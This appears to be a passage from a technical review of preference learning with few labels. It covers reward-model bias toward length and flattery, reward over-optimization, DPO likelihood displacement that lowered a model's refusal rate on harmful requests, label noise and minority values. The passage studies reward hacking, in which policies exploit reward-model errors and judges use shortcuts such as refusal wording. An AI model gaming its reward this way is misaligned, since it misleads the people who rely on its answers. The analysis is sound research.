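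More labels would only confirm the 65.5%. The mistake is treating the format as the reason for the choice. To test for this, the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery, and kept the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. LLM judges picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. The four reward models in the test were trained on a large public collection, so a big dataset doesn't prevent this failure.

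*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a 2026 robotics paper, varied the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per simulated task. It reports that ordinary methods soon stopped improving because further comparisons reinforced the same irrelevant features. A method that also learned from stated reasons kept improving, and it still worked well when 75% of the reasons were missing. A reason such as "because it sets a deadline" rules out length as the explanation for choosing one text over another.

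Small datasets are also riskier if all their answers come from one or two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs written by a single stronger and a single weaker model with pairs from a larger pool, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. With the single pair of models, the policy became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its own writing did not improve as much, apparently because it had learned to recognize the models' habits.

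A reward model that learns the wrong feature can be dangerous in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. A clinic that collects 70 quick comparisons could therefore teach a model to write longer, less safe answers.

One remedy is to add pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, this reduced disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% and left the RewardBench score about the same. Another is to train on ties, such as two equally good letters of different lengths. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the most useful ties for a limited training budget. These methods work best when the developer already suspects a particular feature, and *Rectifying Shortcut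 Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own approach.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the length penalty. They also surveyed 30 published remedies for reward bias and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend checking the trained policy's answers for changes in length, confidence and flattery, because scores on a fixed set of comparisons can't reveal the problem.

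Fixed benchmarks can reward judges for relying on the wrong feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such shortcuts, detected them in several parts of RewardBench 2. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it occurred, so a judge could score well there by recognizing the wording of refusals.

Self-labelling methods are most at risk because they copy any such feature from their seed labels into the labels they generate. A written rubric gives some protection because a person can read it and delete a criterion such as "prefer the longer answer". But a rubric doesn't stop an LLM judge from favouring long or flattering answers for reasons that aren't in it.

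### Over-optimization

Training against a reward model also trains the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of these, and the researchers then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores. The larger model's score, which served as the true reward, first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed

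$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original policy, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is the strength of over-optimization (not the $\beta$ of DPO). The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks when the reward model picks the best of about 12 answers. With about 1,400 answers, the pick is no better on average than a random answer, even though its score has continued to rise. In reinforcement learning, the term $\beta d$ becomes $\beta\log d$.

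More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't help. This is strong evidence against fitting an ordinary reward model from scratch to a few hundred labels. The threshold may be lower for current models, because the experiments used GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters and most few-shot methods start from models that have had extensive preference training.

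A simple model explains part of the effect. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. The expected share of a gain in score that is real is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in the true reward. With fewer labels, the errors are larger and a smaller share of the gain is real. But the true reward never falls in this model, so the observed decline must have another cause. One possible cause is that the errors grow as the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the comparisons.

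A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop optimizing earlier. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-N sampling, that means generating about ten times as many candidate answers when there are ten times as many comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing this divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

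Ensembles can help by lowering an answer's score when their members disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced over-optimization, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it doesn't eliminate the problem. Members that learned from the same 20 labels can all make the same mistake.

Having the reward model write out its reasoning doesn't remove the problem either. In *R-Align*, the policy trained with RRM-32B still collapsed. Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of bias substitution also covers rubric scores and generative judges.

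DeepMind's online training is better protected because it keeps collecting labels on the policy's newest answers. Xie and colleagues' rubric labelled a fixed set of answers for DPO, so the policy couldn't produce new answers during training that the judge would overrate. But Aouad and colleagues note that DPO can still over-optimize a fixed dataset. GEM is more exposed because it has no reference model to constrain it.

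### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss depends only on how the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities changes, so it falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one loses more. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the DPO loss:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred answer | −10 | −11 |
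| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −12 | −16 |
| Gap | 2 | 5 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The loss has improved, but the preferred answer is now only 37% as likely as before. Both answers have become less likely and other texts more likely, and the loss doesn't depend on which texts those are.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that one comparison is enough to cause it. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

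The cause is how the model represents words. In a simplified picture, each word has one number for how affirmative it is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction $-1-(-2) = +1$, towards affirmative words, which favours "Yes" more than "No". Real models represent each word with thousands of numbers, but this can still happen when the two answers are similar.

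For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict the effect from the model's hidden vectors, the numbers it computes at each token before choosing the next. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, their score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = h^+ \cdot h^- - \|h^+\|^2$$

A high score means the answers are similar in the way that matters for displacement. Among sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, those with higher scores consistently caused more displacement.

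In the most serious example, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model also used in GEM and GFRIEND, to refuse harmful requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more.

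Filtering is expensive for someone who starts with 100 labels and would keep five. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, try to use the similar pairs instead. They train with ordinary DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by more than 3. The example in the table, with a gap of 2, would go through a separate procedure:

1. The method makes many small random changes to the model's output layer.
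2. It checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. It combines the results into one update, drops the small entries, and skips the update if too few changes passed the check.

This second stage used only 100 pairs. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected answer fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both moved in the right direction, but the preferred answer became only about 3% more likely. Results on displacement were mixed for Mistral-7B. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.6% with DPO to 35.8%, but 35.8% was the best of five trials.

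*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to use DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality and train the model to imitate the preferred answer in the rest. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than one rating point, so large datasets contain many difficult pairs too. Razin and colleagues show that additional pairs can make displacement worse.

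GFRIEND and Spread Preference Annotation are exposed to this failure because both use DPO on pairs of outputs from the same model, which may be very similar. Active selection adds to the risk if it favours similar answers that are hard to rank. A rubric that only guides a judge avoids this failure, as does MRM, which adjusts a reward model, not the policy.

### Wrong labels and disagreement

Suppose the formal letter wins 16 of 20 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, formality adds $\log(16/4) = 1.39$ points to the reward. If the tenant clicks on the wrong letter once, lowering the count to 15, the estimate falls to 1.10. With 2,400 wins in 3,000 comparisons, one wrong click changes the estimate by only 0.002 points, about 140 times less.

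Large datasets contain more wrong labels than small ones, but the share of labels that are wrong is more predictable. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 13% chance that at least four of 20 labels (20%) are wrong. Among 3,000 labels, the share will almost always be between 9% and 11%. Random errors also make preferences look weaker than they are, and a larger dataset doesn't correct that by itself.

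People disagree far more often than they misclick. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in only 66.2% of cases. If one answer is really better and the lawyers err independently, a majority vote of three would be right 73% of the time. But at three labels per comparison, a budget of 20 labels covers only six comparisons. If the lawyers disagree because they have different standards, voting hides that difference.

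A model can still learn from very noisy labels if it has enough comparisons. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random choices that reversed 33.6% of the labels, and reward still grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, roughly as predicted. They suspect that noisy labels require larger samples before this pattern becomes clear.

Removing bad labels is difficult with a small dataset. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how each of 5,000 training pairs affected performance on other comparisons. Some pairs made the model worse. Others had so much influence that the model learned a few pairs very well at the expense of many more. Pairs between these extremes worked best, but they differed from model to model. Training on a selected 50% to 64% of the data worked better than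 training on all of it. The analysis used 3,000 further labelled pairs for validation, as many as GEM and GFRIEND had for training.

Among the few-shot methods, GFRIEND is especially vulnerable to wrong labels. Confidence weighting gives partial protection against them. Singh and colleagues make FSPO less dependent on particular examples by drawing a new subset of a user's choices each time that user comes up in training. In their human study, however, each participant's examples were fixed.

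### Whose values the labels carry

A single user's labels should reflect that user's values, but when a few people label answers for many others, they may miss what a minority wants. If 10% of a clinic's patients want something different from the rest, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of them. Collecting 3,000 labels from the same five people doesn't change that chance, but a panel of 50 reduces it to 0.5%. Large datasets have the same weakness if their labellers are alike, and even when a minority is included, the majority's labels can outweigh theirs.

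A small set of labels also leaves many choices open, and the model fills them in. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with rankings of individual items. Someone who ranks pizza, sushi, pasta and soup in that order might prefer either pizza with soup or sushi with pasta. On 60 questions of this kind, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B almost never recognized that the ranking left the answer open, although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer.

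GEM and the 70-pair rubric fill in the missing preferences mainly from the language model, FSPO from simulated users, and GPO and MRM from other people. Active learning can get them from the user instead, but only if the available pairs cover them.
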